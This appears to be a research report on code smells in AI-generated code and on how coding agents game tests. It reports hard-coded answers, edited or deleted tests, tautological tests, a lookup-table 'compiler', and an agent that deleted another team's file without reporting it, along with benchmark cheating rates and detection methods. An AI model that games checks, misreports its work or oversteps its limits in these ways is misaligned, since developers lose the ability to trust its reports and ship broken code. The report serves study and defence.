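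Pylint warns about exception handlers that catch everything, and ESLint warns about empty ones. Neither flags a handler that logs a vague message and returns an empty list. A better check is a test that gives the program a damaged file and requires it to report an error. Broad handlers are sometimes right, for example at the outermost level of a web server, where one failed request shouldn't stop the others.

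*AIRA* (2026), which proposes a way to inspect AI-written code, describes a consistent tendency for such code to fail quietly. Karpathy complained in October 2025 that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions" and suspected their training was the cause. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that faulty exception handling made up a larger share of warnings in AI-generated code than in human code from the same repositories. In Improta and colleagues' Java sample, however, overly broad exception handlers were among the five most common defects in human code but not in any AI model's code.

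### Needless checks and fallbacks

```python
def add_to_basket(basket: Basket, item: Item):
    if basket is None:
        basket = Basket()
    basket.items.append(item)
```

The first line declares that `basket` always exists, so the check is unnecessary, and it hides the fault if a bug elsewhere passes `None`. The function then puts the item into a new basket that no other code can access, and the customer's item disappears. Without the check, the program would have stopped at the actual fault. Some type checkers can report conditions that can never be true. Otherwise, a reviewer can ask what would have to happen for the fallback to run.

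*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements. It uses 200 pairs of programming tasks that are identical except that one task in each pair includes a fact that makes a precaution unnecessary, such as a type that rules out invalid input. When that fact was present, eight models took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 58.7% (Claude Opus 5) of runs.

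These figures include extra test runs, backups and repeated requests for confirmation. For risks that could not occur, the category closest to needless checks in the code, the range was 12.7% to 48.7%. Telling the agents that the risk was impossible made little difference, as they guarded against it in 30.2% of runs on average when told and 39.2% when not.

More capable models did not reliably take fewer unnecessary precautions. Opus 5 completed 95.8% of the tasks, the second-highest rate, but took the most unnecessary precautions. Tests don't catch the problem, since 92.7% of the runs with needless precautions still passed. Twenty experienced developers, who did not know which model had written what, would have accepted the work unchanged in 38% of cases with needless precautions and 78% of cases without them.

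*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists a related fault, "unwarranted abstraction", in which an agent over-engineers a trivial task.

### Dead code and unused compatibility layers

```python
def get_price(item):
    """Kept for backward compatibility."""
    return final_price(item.total, item.code)
```

An agent that renames a function may keep the old name as a wrapper, in case other code still uses it. This makes sense in a library with outside users. In the online shop, where the agent has already updated every call, the wrapper only gives later developers and agents a second way to call the same function.

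Linters easily find unused variables, arguments and imports. They usually don't report an unused function like `get_price`, because another program might call it. Finding unused functions takes a tool that searches the whole codebase, such as Vulture for Python or Knip for TypeScript, and someone who knows whether other programs call them.

Unused parameters are among the best-documented smells in AI-written code. In Improta and colleagues' Python sample, human code had about 27,000 unused parameters, GPT-3.5's had 33,000, DeepSeek-Coder's had 112,000 and Qwen2.5-Coder's had 213,000. The setup probably inflated the difference, since the models had to include the human function's parameters even if their own solution didn't need them. None of these studies counts compatibility layers separately.

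Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that developers and agents later removed 7.33% of the functions and classes in agents' pull requests, after a median of three days. For people's pull requests, the figures were 4.10% and 34 days. Quick removal could mean that the code was never needed, or that somebody was tidying up properly.

### Loosened types

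```typescript
const order: any = await loadOrder(id);
showTotal(order.totl);
```

If code reads `order.totl` instead of `order.total`, TypeScript normally reports the misspelling. Giving `order` the type `any` switches off that check. An agent that can't resolve a type error can use `any` to suppress it, but the customer then sees a missing total. A lint rule can forbid `any`, and a reviewer can search a diff for new uses of it and for forced type conversions.

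The evidence that loosening types does much damage is weak. *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022), a study of JavaScript and TypeScript projects from before coding agents, found no significant link between avoiding `any` and having fewer bugs. None of the large studies described here reports how often agents loosen types.

### Redundant comments

```python
# Increase the quantity by one
quantity += 1
```

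A comment that repeats the code does little harm until somebody changes the code and leaves the comment as it was. Linters can't detect whether a comment is useful, so the practical test is whether a reader would lose anything if it were deleted.

Mao and colleagues found a higher proportion of comments in AI-generated files than in human-written ones. However, they identified AI-generated code by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", so every AI file in their sample had at least one comment. That must account for some of the difference.

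### Calls to things that don't exist

Devin added a call like this to Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages (shortened here):

```python
response = await self.async_generate_llms_text(
    url,
    show_full_text=show_full_text,
    cache=cache,
)
```

The program crashes when it reaches this line because the function has no variable called `cache`. Python doesn't check names in advance, so code like this can enter a project unnoticed. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days.

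Undefined names made up 82% of the runtime bugs in the earlier version of Liu and colleagues' study. Cynthia and colleagues found a similar problem in merged bug fixes, where about half of the bugs were calls with the wrong number of arguments. Undefined names are the easiest smell in this catalogue to detect, because Pylint reports them, TypeScript's compiler rejects them, and any test that runs the line will fail.

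### Several smells in one feature

In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, the software developer Erik Doernenburg (2026) describes how such smells arise during ordinary work. His Mac application, CCMenu, shows whether a project's latest build succeeded. It already supported GitHub, and he asked an agent to add support for GitLab, a competing service.

GitHub and GitLab both accept requests with or without an access token, a kind of password. CCMenu's code for GitHub therefore marks the token as optional, but the agent's new functions for GitLab required one. The code still compiled because nothing called those functions without a token yet.

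When the agent later built the screen for adding GitLab projects, which had no token to pass, the compiler reported an error. Doernenburg pasted the message back to the agent, just as Karpathy did when vibe coding. The agent changed the call so that it passed an empty text if there was no token:

```swift
// The agent's fix, which every call would need
GitLabAPI.requestForGroupProjects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")

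// The better fix, made once where the function is declared
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String?) -> URLRequest
```

The better fix adds a single question mark. The agent's version worked, but it gave the program a second way to express "no token", which every later developer would have to know about.

The agent also proposed a cache that the program didn't need, and couldn't give a reason for it. It wrote complicated logic for an overlap between users and organisations that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab. In several places it rebuilt web addresses instead of calling the existing functions, and often left out those functions' option to use a different address for testing.

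Doernenburg tried the task twice, first with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the coding tool Windsurf and months later with Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. The newer model needed less correction, though he still found its code "by no means high quality". He calls his account an anecdote. Most of these faults would have stayed in the code if he had been vibe coding, because the program compiled and did what he had asked.

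### Do people write the same smells?

Human programmers produce the same smells, but in different proportions. In Improta and colleagues' Python sample, the most common human defect by far was access to protected members, with about 202,000 cases, compared with 7,000 for GPT-3.5. The same defect is among the most frequent in Liu and colleagues' AI commits, so a count without a human baseline can mislead. In general, human code had more of the problems of large, old programs, such as complex control flow, while AI code had more unused parameters and, in Java, more leftover debugging output. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), an earlier paper on the Python and Java data, describes the AI code as simpler but more repetitive.

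Neither human nor AI code was consistently cleaner. Pylint found at least one defect in 55% of the human Python functions, 39% of GPT-3.5's and 62% of Qwen2.5-Coder's. These models are old, and they wrote single functions without seeing the surrounding project. Improta and colleagues also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks. About two thirds of its solutions had defects, but the tasks came from a collection of tasks chosen because they tend to cause problems.

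Mao and colleagues studied AI-generated code that developers had kept. They matched functions and files with human code of similar size from the same repository, written before the project's first known use of AI. Most differences in structure were tiny. The static-analysis tool CodeQL gave 10.0 warnings per thousand lines of AI code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. Developers had probably already corrected or rejected the worst AI code, so this result is weak evidence about code that nobody reads.

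Other comparisons are also mixed. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a study in which Java code from four AI models had more smells than professional solutions, and the gap widened on more complex tasks. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. However, developers mostly revert changes that cause trouble, and a needless fallback or a duplicate function rarely causes trouble right away.

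### Why studies disagree about duplication

The results conflict most on copied code. It nearly doubled over the course of the problems in *SlopCodeBench*, but projects that adopted Cursor had only a 7% rise in their share of duplicated lines, not a statistically significant change. Cynthia and colleagues found that duplicated lines stayed below 3% in agents' bug fixes. Mao and colleagues found more duplication in human files (27.6% of lines) than in AI-generated ones (14.3%).

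Much of the conflict probably comes from the setting. In *SlopCodeBench*, the agent wrote the whole program, while a project that adopts Cursor already has a lot of code, which dilutes any change. Suppose 10% of a 50,000-line codebase is duplicated, and developers then add 10,000 lines. If the duplicated share rises by 7%, from 10% to 10.7%, the codebase has 6,420 duplicated lines instead of 5,000. The additional 1,420 lines are 14.2% of the new code, a rate 42% higher than the old one. A small and uncertain rise across the whole project can therefore come from a considerable rise in the new code, although the Cursor data don't show whether this happened.

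A bug fix usually changes a few existing lines and gives the agent little reason to write a new function, so Cynthia and colleagues' low figure is weak evidence about new features.

Mao and colleagues' finding that human code had more duplication than AI code is harder to explain. They selected up to two human files for each AI file, often from the same folder, which made the human files more likely to resemble one another. But human code still had more duplication when they repeated the analysis with only one human file per AI file. Another possible explanation is that developers who label files as AI-generated use AI for self-contained work, where there is little code to copy.

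Most of these tools look for matching text, so they would miss the two discount calculations in the basket and the invoice. Huang and colleagues found this kind of copy more often in agents' pull requests. Agents copy a lot when they build a program alone. In established projects, there is no good evidence that they paste more text than people do, and the evidence that they rewrite more existing logic comes from one project.

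### How tidy code can mislead a reviewer

In *SWE-CI*, the benchmark in which agents update real Python projects over many rounds, Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the human versions, using only tasks the agents had solved. Code from 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human code on Pylint, but code from all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index.

The Pylint score starts at 10 and falls with each finding, relative to the size of the program. The default formula is:

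```
score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactoring hints + style violations) / statements
```

A program with 100 statements and eight overlong lines scores 10 − 10 × 8/100 = 9.2. If an agent shortens the lines but introduces one undefined variable, the score rises to 10 − 10 × 5/100 = 9.5, even though the program may now crash. Neat formatting and naming raise the score, but it measures almost nothing about design.

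The Maintainability Index uses size and complexity instead. Versions differ slightly, but a common one is:

```
index = 100/171 × (171 − 5.2 × ln(volume) − 0.23 × complexity − 16.2 × ln(lines))
```

Volume grows with the total number of symbols in the code and the number of distinct symbols. A higher index is better. A function with eight lines, a complexity of 3 and a volume of 260 scores 63. If the function grows to 16 lines, with a complexity of 5 and a volume of 520, its score drops to 54.

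Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents' code looks clean but is too complex underneath. The agents also changed fewer lines than the human developers had, and Chen and colleagues think the humans used their extra lines to improve the structure. This is plausible, but the researchers counted only wins and losses, not their size, so some of the losses may have been tiny.

The index doesn't detect duplication. If an agent pastes the eight-line function into three files, each copy still scores 63, and the average per function doesn't change. The index also favours short functions, whatever they do. In Improta and colleagues' study, every AI model scored better than the human code. But the AI functions were about half as long, partly because they seemed to leave out error handling and unusual cases, so the researchers warn against treating the scores as a success. The result in *SWE-CI*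 was the opposite. There, the agents had to fit their changes into existing programs and satisfy the same tests as the human code, so they had less room to leave things out.

Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments, and found less anger and disgust in comments on agents' pull requests than on people's. They suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful, but this is a guess, since they didn't test whether reviewers had overlooked particular copies of code. Another explanation may be that people see no point in getting angry with a machine.

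The agent's fix in CCMenu would have passed this kind of review easily, because it was short and well formatted and made the error go away. A developer had to know why the token was optional to see what was wrong with the fix.

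## How do coding agents game tests, and how often?

Coding agents game tests by writing code that works only for the tested cases, by changing or switching off tests, and by writing tests that check nothing. How often they do it depends heavily on the situation. GPT-5 gamed the tests on 76% of tasks in one experiment and fewer than 1% in another. The rate also varies by model, from 0.8% of runs to 62.8% in the latest broad test of cheating. With auto-merge, code that passes only because the agent gamed the tests goes straight into the codebase.

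### Four ways to pass without doing the work

Suppose the online shop has two tests for the code SPRING, which takes 10% off orders of 50 or more:

```python
def test_large_order():
    assert final_price(100, "SPRING") == 90

def test_small_order():
    assert final_price(40, "SPRING") == 40
```

An agent could return the expected answers for the inputs it knows about, which programmers call hard-coding:

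```python
def final_price(total, code):
    if total == 100:
        return 90
    return total
```

Both tests pass, but an order of 200 gets no discount, and an order of exactly 100 gets one without a code.

The agent could also leave the function unfinished and change the tests. It might delete the failing test, mark it to be skipped, or weaken it to `assert final_price(100, "SPRING") <= 100`, which passes without any discount. An edited test doesn't prove that the agent is gaming the tests, though. If the owner raises the discount to 15%, somebody has to change the expected price.

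When the agent writes the tests itself, it can write one that cannot fail. This one compares the function with itself:

```python
def test_spring_discount():
    assert final_price(100, "SPRING") == final_price(100, "SPRING")
```

Finally, a test can replace the part it is supposed to check. Developers often use stand-ins for good reasons, for example so that a test of the checkout doesn't charge a real card. It becomes gaming when the stand-in takes the place of the function under test:

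```python
def test_spring_discount():
    final_price = lambda total, code: 90   # stand-in for the real function
    assert final_price(100, "SPRING") == 90
```

This test never runs the shop's own code. Like the test that compares the function with itself, it may do no harm while the real function is correct, but it will still pass if a later change breaks the function. FrontierCode's rule for agents' own tests would catch both. The main experiments on test gaming supply their own tests, so they don't show how often agents write empty ones.

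### Tests that contradict the task

Gaming is hard to count, because a test result looks the same whether or not the agent solved the problem. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini got around this by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. They took 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real Python projects, and 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

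1. It changed one expected value. If the task description implies that an order costs 90, the test might now require 91.
2. It added a contradictory line, so that the same test requires both 90 and 91.

For the bug-fixing tasks, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the correct human fix failed the altered tests. They told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the task description. An agent that follows these instructions will fail, so the percentage of tasks an agent passes shows how often it cheats.

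On the bug-fixing tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. When only a single value was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the bug-fixing tasks but only 2.9% of the short problems. These results are from 2025, and all three models are now several generations old.

On contradictory bug-fixing tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Besides editing tests and hard-coding answers, they sometimes returned a special value that counts as equal to anything, or counted calls to a function so that it could return a different answer the second time. The last two methods don't change the test files, so a check for edited tests would miss them.

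Cheating was more common on the altered versions of *easier* tasks. This may be because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the codebase.

It is debatable whether every pass is cheating. In one example, a test from scikit-learn required two things to differ that should have been the same. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement and added a comment explaining why. The edit broke the rule against changing tests, but it corrected a mistake in the test. A developer might well have wanted that correction, provided somebody read the explanation. Passing a test by using a value that counts as equal to anything is much harder to defend.

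### What reduced the cheating

On the short problems, the rate of cheating depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt asked the models to write a function that passed all the tests, without editing the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the contradictory tasks. When it told them to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. The effect was smaller on the bug-fixing tasks, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. A vibe coder who types "make the tests pass" is giving the looser kind of instruction.

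Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents solved fewer of the normal, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access avoided this drop in performance. It worked best for models such as Opus 4.1 that cheated mostly by editing the tests, and it did nothing to prevent hard-coded answers.

Another remedy was to let agents submit a phrase that ended the task and flagged it for a person. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory bug-fixing tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. This remedy needs a person to respond to the flag, and an unattended agent with auto-merge doesn't have one.

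Letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed increased cheating on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%, while raising the average pass rate on normal bug-fixing tasks from 80% to 83%. Coding agents normally work in this kind of loop.

### Cheating on problems that can be solved

Most real tasks can be solved without cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested agents on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem, an unfinished solution, a file of test cases and the script that ran them. It could read and edit everything in the folder.

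In nine of the problems, the tests were unfair because they rejected some valid answers or contained mistakes. On the other 145, the three commercial coding agents produced these results:

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
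| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test script | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

Clear gaming was rare. A rate of 0.7% is a single problem. A *heuristic solution* uses a method that handles many of the test cases but not the whole problem. For example, it might solve small inputs properly and return 0 for every large one. Gabor and colleagues consider this undesirable but don't count it as reward hacking, because it may be the agent's best effort. So Claude Code's rate is 2.1% without heuristic solutions and 22.8% with them.

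Gemini CLI deleted the test script only after its solution had passed, apparently because it was trained to clean up after itself. In the one case where it changed the script, its solution was correct anyway.

On the nine unfair problems, Codex hard-coded answers in four, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, and some were almost impossible to pass honestly. Still, all three hard-coded answers far more often when an honest solution had little or no chance of passing.

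Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in the same coding tool. They found no significant overall trend in test gaming over time. Anthropic's reasoning models gamed fewer tests with each generation, but they also solved more of the problems, which may explain the decline. They might still game tests on harder problems.

### Three ways to detect gaming

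Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests, AI judges and a check for edited test files. For the held-out tests, they set aside 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. They flagged a solution as suspect if it passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test.

Across the three commercial agents, 14 solutions fitted this pattern. Human reviewers judged seven of them to be reward hacking and three to be heuristic solutions. The other four were false positives, honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

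Held-out tests also missed some cases. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test because the hidden tests happened not to expose the flaw. On the fair problems, two of its three hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests. The method does not count such failures, although the agent had tried to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* also counts only the attempts that succeed.

An AI judge reads the problem and the finished code and decides whether the solution is legitimate. On the fair problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human reviewers every time, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. These results are limited evidence, because the solutions from Codex and Claude Code contained only 12 confirmed cases of gaming. People reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged, so nobody knows how many cases all three methods missed.

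Checking for edits only requires comparing the test files before and after the agent's work. The comparison reliably detects changes but doesn't show why the agent made them. Most of the changes it flagged here were harmless deletions by Gemini CLI, and it can't detect hard-coding.

AI judges catch less cheating in larger programs. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems, but on bug-fixing tasks Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 57–65%. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the agent was asked to stop the web framework Django from using outdated names for its database settings. The altered test required Django to prefer an outdated name, so the agent wrote code that did and justified it as "backward compatibility". Opus 4 accepted this explanation, as the AI reviewer in Heumann's project had accepted similar excuses.

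No single method is enough, but they complement one another. A project can lock its test files, run hidden tests on every change and send only the suspicious results to a judge, so that the judge doesn't have to read everything. The hidden tests' error messages must stay hidden too, because an agent that sees them and gets to try again is in effect working with visible tests.

### When each feature works only on its own

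*EvilGenie* uses short contest problems. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 much larger tasks, such as building a database or a spreadsheet program from a written specification. Human-scale solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a program that reads a common data format to about 110,000 for the core of an operating system.

For each task, the agent sees tests that check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features, as real users would. Both kinds of test cover only what the specification requires, so a program that fully meets it should pass them all. Zhao and colleagues measure what they call the reward hacking gap:

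```
gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate
```

Suppose an agent builds the online shop and passes all 50 visible tests, which check discount codes, gift cards and refunds separately. It then passes 60 of 100 held-out tests, which include refunding an order paid for partly with a gift card. The gap is 100% − 60% = 40 percentage points, which the visible tests alone would not reveal.

Real gaps were often this large. Agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests in most setups, but Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. More capable models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero.

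The worst gaps also grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues looked at the 90th percentile, the level that nine out of ten runs stay below. It rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution:

```
rise in gap = 27 × log₁₀(larger size / smaller size)

5,000 → 50,000 lines:  27 × 1    = 27 points
5,000 → 15,000 lines:  27 × 0.48 ≈ 13 points
```

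This trend predicts individual projects poorly. Its R², which measures how closely the data follow the trend, is 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some small tasks had features that were hard to combine, and some large ones divided neatly into separate parts.

### The compiler that didn't compile

The most blatant case in *SpecBench* involved a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The visible tests gave it programs written in C and compared their output with the expected output. Codex's 2,900-line "compiler" was a lookup table that recognised each program from the visible tests and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

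Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software directing the agent kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it kept the lookup table instead. A project that merges whatever passes its checks would also accept the lookup table.

Zhao and colleagues found that the gap persisted as agents kept working, and the worst cases often got worse. They had seen a similar gap in earlier experiments, where agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. Many of these programs ran faster by themselves but gave no benefit inside a complete AI system. The gap between the share of tasks with an apparent improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 attempts to 57.8 after 100.

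### Is a gap always gaming?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a sign that the agent has gamed the tests, but honest mistakes can also produce one. On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining two tables and for grouping the results. Each part worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't find the columns from the join. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases.

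They also let agents see tests that combine features. On the database task, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9, as expected if the agents had merely neglected whatever the tests left out. But it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly moved on several others, which suggests that the agents found those combinations difficult.

Human supervision doesn't always close the gap between visible and held-out test scores either. Claude Opus 4.6 had built a separate 186,000-line C compiler under continuous supervision, and it passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is more simply an omission in testing, because the tests used during the compiler's development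 contained only valid programs.

The gap is therefore better evidence of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality than of how often agents cheat. The online shop's customers are equally badly off whether the agent cheated or designed the database poorly, but the remedies differ. Stricter instructions may stop an agent from hard-coding answers, but they won't make it good at designing a database.

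### Rates for current models

The newest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, including these:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
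| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

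Gray Swan's rates also include ways other than test gaming of defeating the purpose of a task or overstepping its limits. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

Even a low rate matters if an agent often gets the chance to cheat. Gray Swan warns that "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions", as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. In the earlier example of a project with 630 merges in three weeks, suppose that one change in ten offers a temptation like those in Gray Swan's scenarios:

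```
tempting changes = 630 × 0.1  = 63

at  0.8%:  63 × 0.008 ≈  0.5 expected cases
at  4.1%:  63 × 0.041 ≈  2.6
at 62.8%:  63 × 0.628 ≈ 40
```

The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real share. But the choice of model clearly makes a large difference, especially if nobody reads the changes.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates for some of the same models. The rates were 11% for Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 78% for Grok 4.7. The benchmark covers ten kinds of work, from mathematics to board games. Most of its tasks include a planted clue that leads to something the agent shouldn't use, such as a file containing the answer.

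In the software category, the agent had to fix a bug, and cheating meant looking for the existing fix in the project's history. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never did this. Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 5% of tasks, Grok 4.7 in 15%, Kimi K3 in 53% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 68%. So a model that cheats almost everywhere else may rarely cheat at bug-fixing. The category doesn't measure whether the models edit tests or hard-code answers.

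### Why rates from different tests cannot be compared

The results for GPT-5 show how much the rate depends on the test. The last row comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as Gabor and colleagues report it:

| Situation | GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench*, bug-fixing, one wrong expected value | 76% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, bug-fixing, contradictory tests | 54% |
| The same, with the option to call a person | 9% |
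| *ImpossibleBench*, short problems, one wrong expected value | 2.9% |
| *EvilGenie*, nine problems with unfair tests | 44.4% |
| *EvilGenie*, 145 problems with fair tests | 0.7% |
| METR's software and research tasks | 2.3% |

Much of this variation comes from how easy and tempting each test makes cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents can pass only by cheating, while most problems in *EvilGenie* have an honest solution. The wording of a task also affects the rate. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task so that agents had to demonstrate their ability against other players instead of beating the best chess programs, and cheating fell sharply. Adding "Don't cheat!" can also lower the rate, but a test that includes this warning may underestimate cheating in everyday use, where people rarely give one.

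The software around a model can affect how often it cheats as much as the model itself does. Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate averaged 41.6% in its developer's own coding tool and 96.6% in a general-purpose one.

Evaluations also differ in how they count cheating. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, while the software category of *CheatBench* counts a task if the agent cheated in any recorded attempt. If an agent cheats in 10% of runs and tries each task five times, with independent attempts, it would cheat at least once in 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of tasks.

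Definitions and detection methods differ as well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts any action that goes beyond the task's scope or breaks the rules. It finds these actions with an AI monitor, which may miss some, so it describes its rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its cheating figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

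Comparisons between models are therefore much more reliable within a single test. GPT-6 Astra scored 47% in *CheatBench* in September, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% in Gray Swan's tracker in December. The models faced different tasks under different rules, so we can't conclude from these scores that the newer model cheats less, though it may well do so.

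## Why do agents game tests instead of reporting failure?

Coding agents probably game tests because their training rewards them for passing tests but not for honestly reporting failure. They do it most when honest work is unlikely to pass. Clear instructions make gaming less common but don't eliminate it, and penalties can teach a model to hide it. Developers publish too little about their training to establish the cause in commercial models, so the most direct evidence comes from experiments on smaller, open models.

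### How training strengthens a shortcut

A language model first learns to predict text, including a lot of code. Developers then improve its coding with *reinforcement learning* (RL), which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In programming and mathematics an automatic checker can give the reward, an approach that the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A common version works like this:

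1. The model receives a task, such as adding a discount code to the shop, and makes several attempts.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt. An attempt that passes scores 1, and one that fails scores 0.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

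If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Each passing attempt gets a push of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failing one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. An attempt that stops and correctly explains that a test contradicts the request also scores 0, so training discourages it as much as broken code.

If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the task. But if one attempt passes by using a shortcut, it scores 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 above the average, the largest margin possible in a group of eight. Training therefore reinforces shortcuts most strongly on tasks that the model can't solve honestly.

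A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can change a model. Suppose it takes a shortcut in 10% of attempts, and that shortcuts pass the tests 90% of the time and honest attempts 30%. After each round, the developer keeps only the attempts that passed and trains the model to imitate them. Out of 100 attempts, 9 pass by the shortcut and 27 pass honestly, so the shortcut's share rises to 9/36 = 25%. The odds of a shortcut triple in every round:

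```
new odds = old odds × (shortcut pass rate / honest pass rate)
         = old odds × (0.9 / 0.3)
```

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 36% | 27% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 84% | 3% |

The pass rate more than doubles while honest solutions almost disappear. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models. Cheating set in when the rate of genuine success stopped rising in two of the models and when it fell in two others.

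Real training is less one-sided than the example, because the model also gets better at honest coding and developers fix some of the shortcuts they find. Training can strengthen a shortcut only after the model has used it at least once.

### Training tests that accept wrong code

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write code changes that would pass the tests for 49 bug-fixing tasks without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing change and the correct fix to compare their behavior. On 11 tasks (22.4%), a change passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, produced such changes on 57.8% of tasks. The audit was first published in June 2026, and a November revision corrected some of its figures.

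Both models had seen part of the correct fix, which a model in training would not see. When Rajan withheld it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. Some of the differences may also be harmless. Only 8.2% of Sonnet 4's tasks and 21.8% of Sonnet 5.5's had a difference that affected a case mentioned in the bug report.

Such attacks show what the tests allow, but not what models learn from them, so Rajan also examined 873 solutions from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. The agent's developers had kept each solution because it passed the tests. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong, and other AI reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked these verdicts. One of the wrong fixes skipped the exact path that the test examined. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table.

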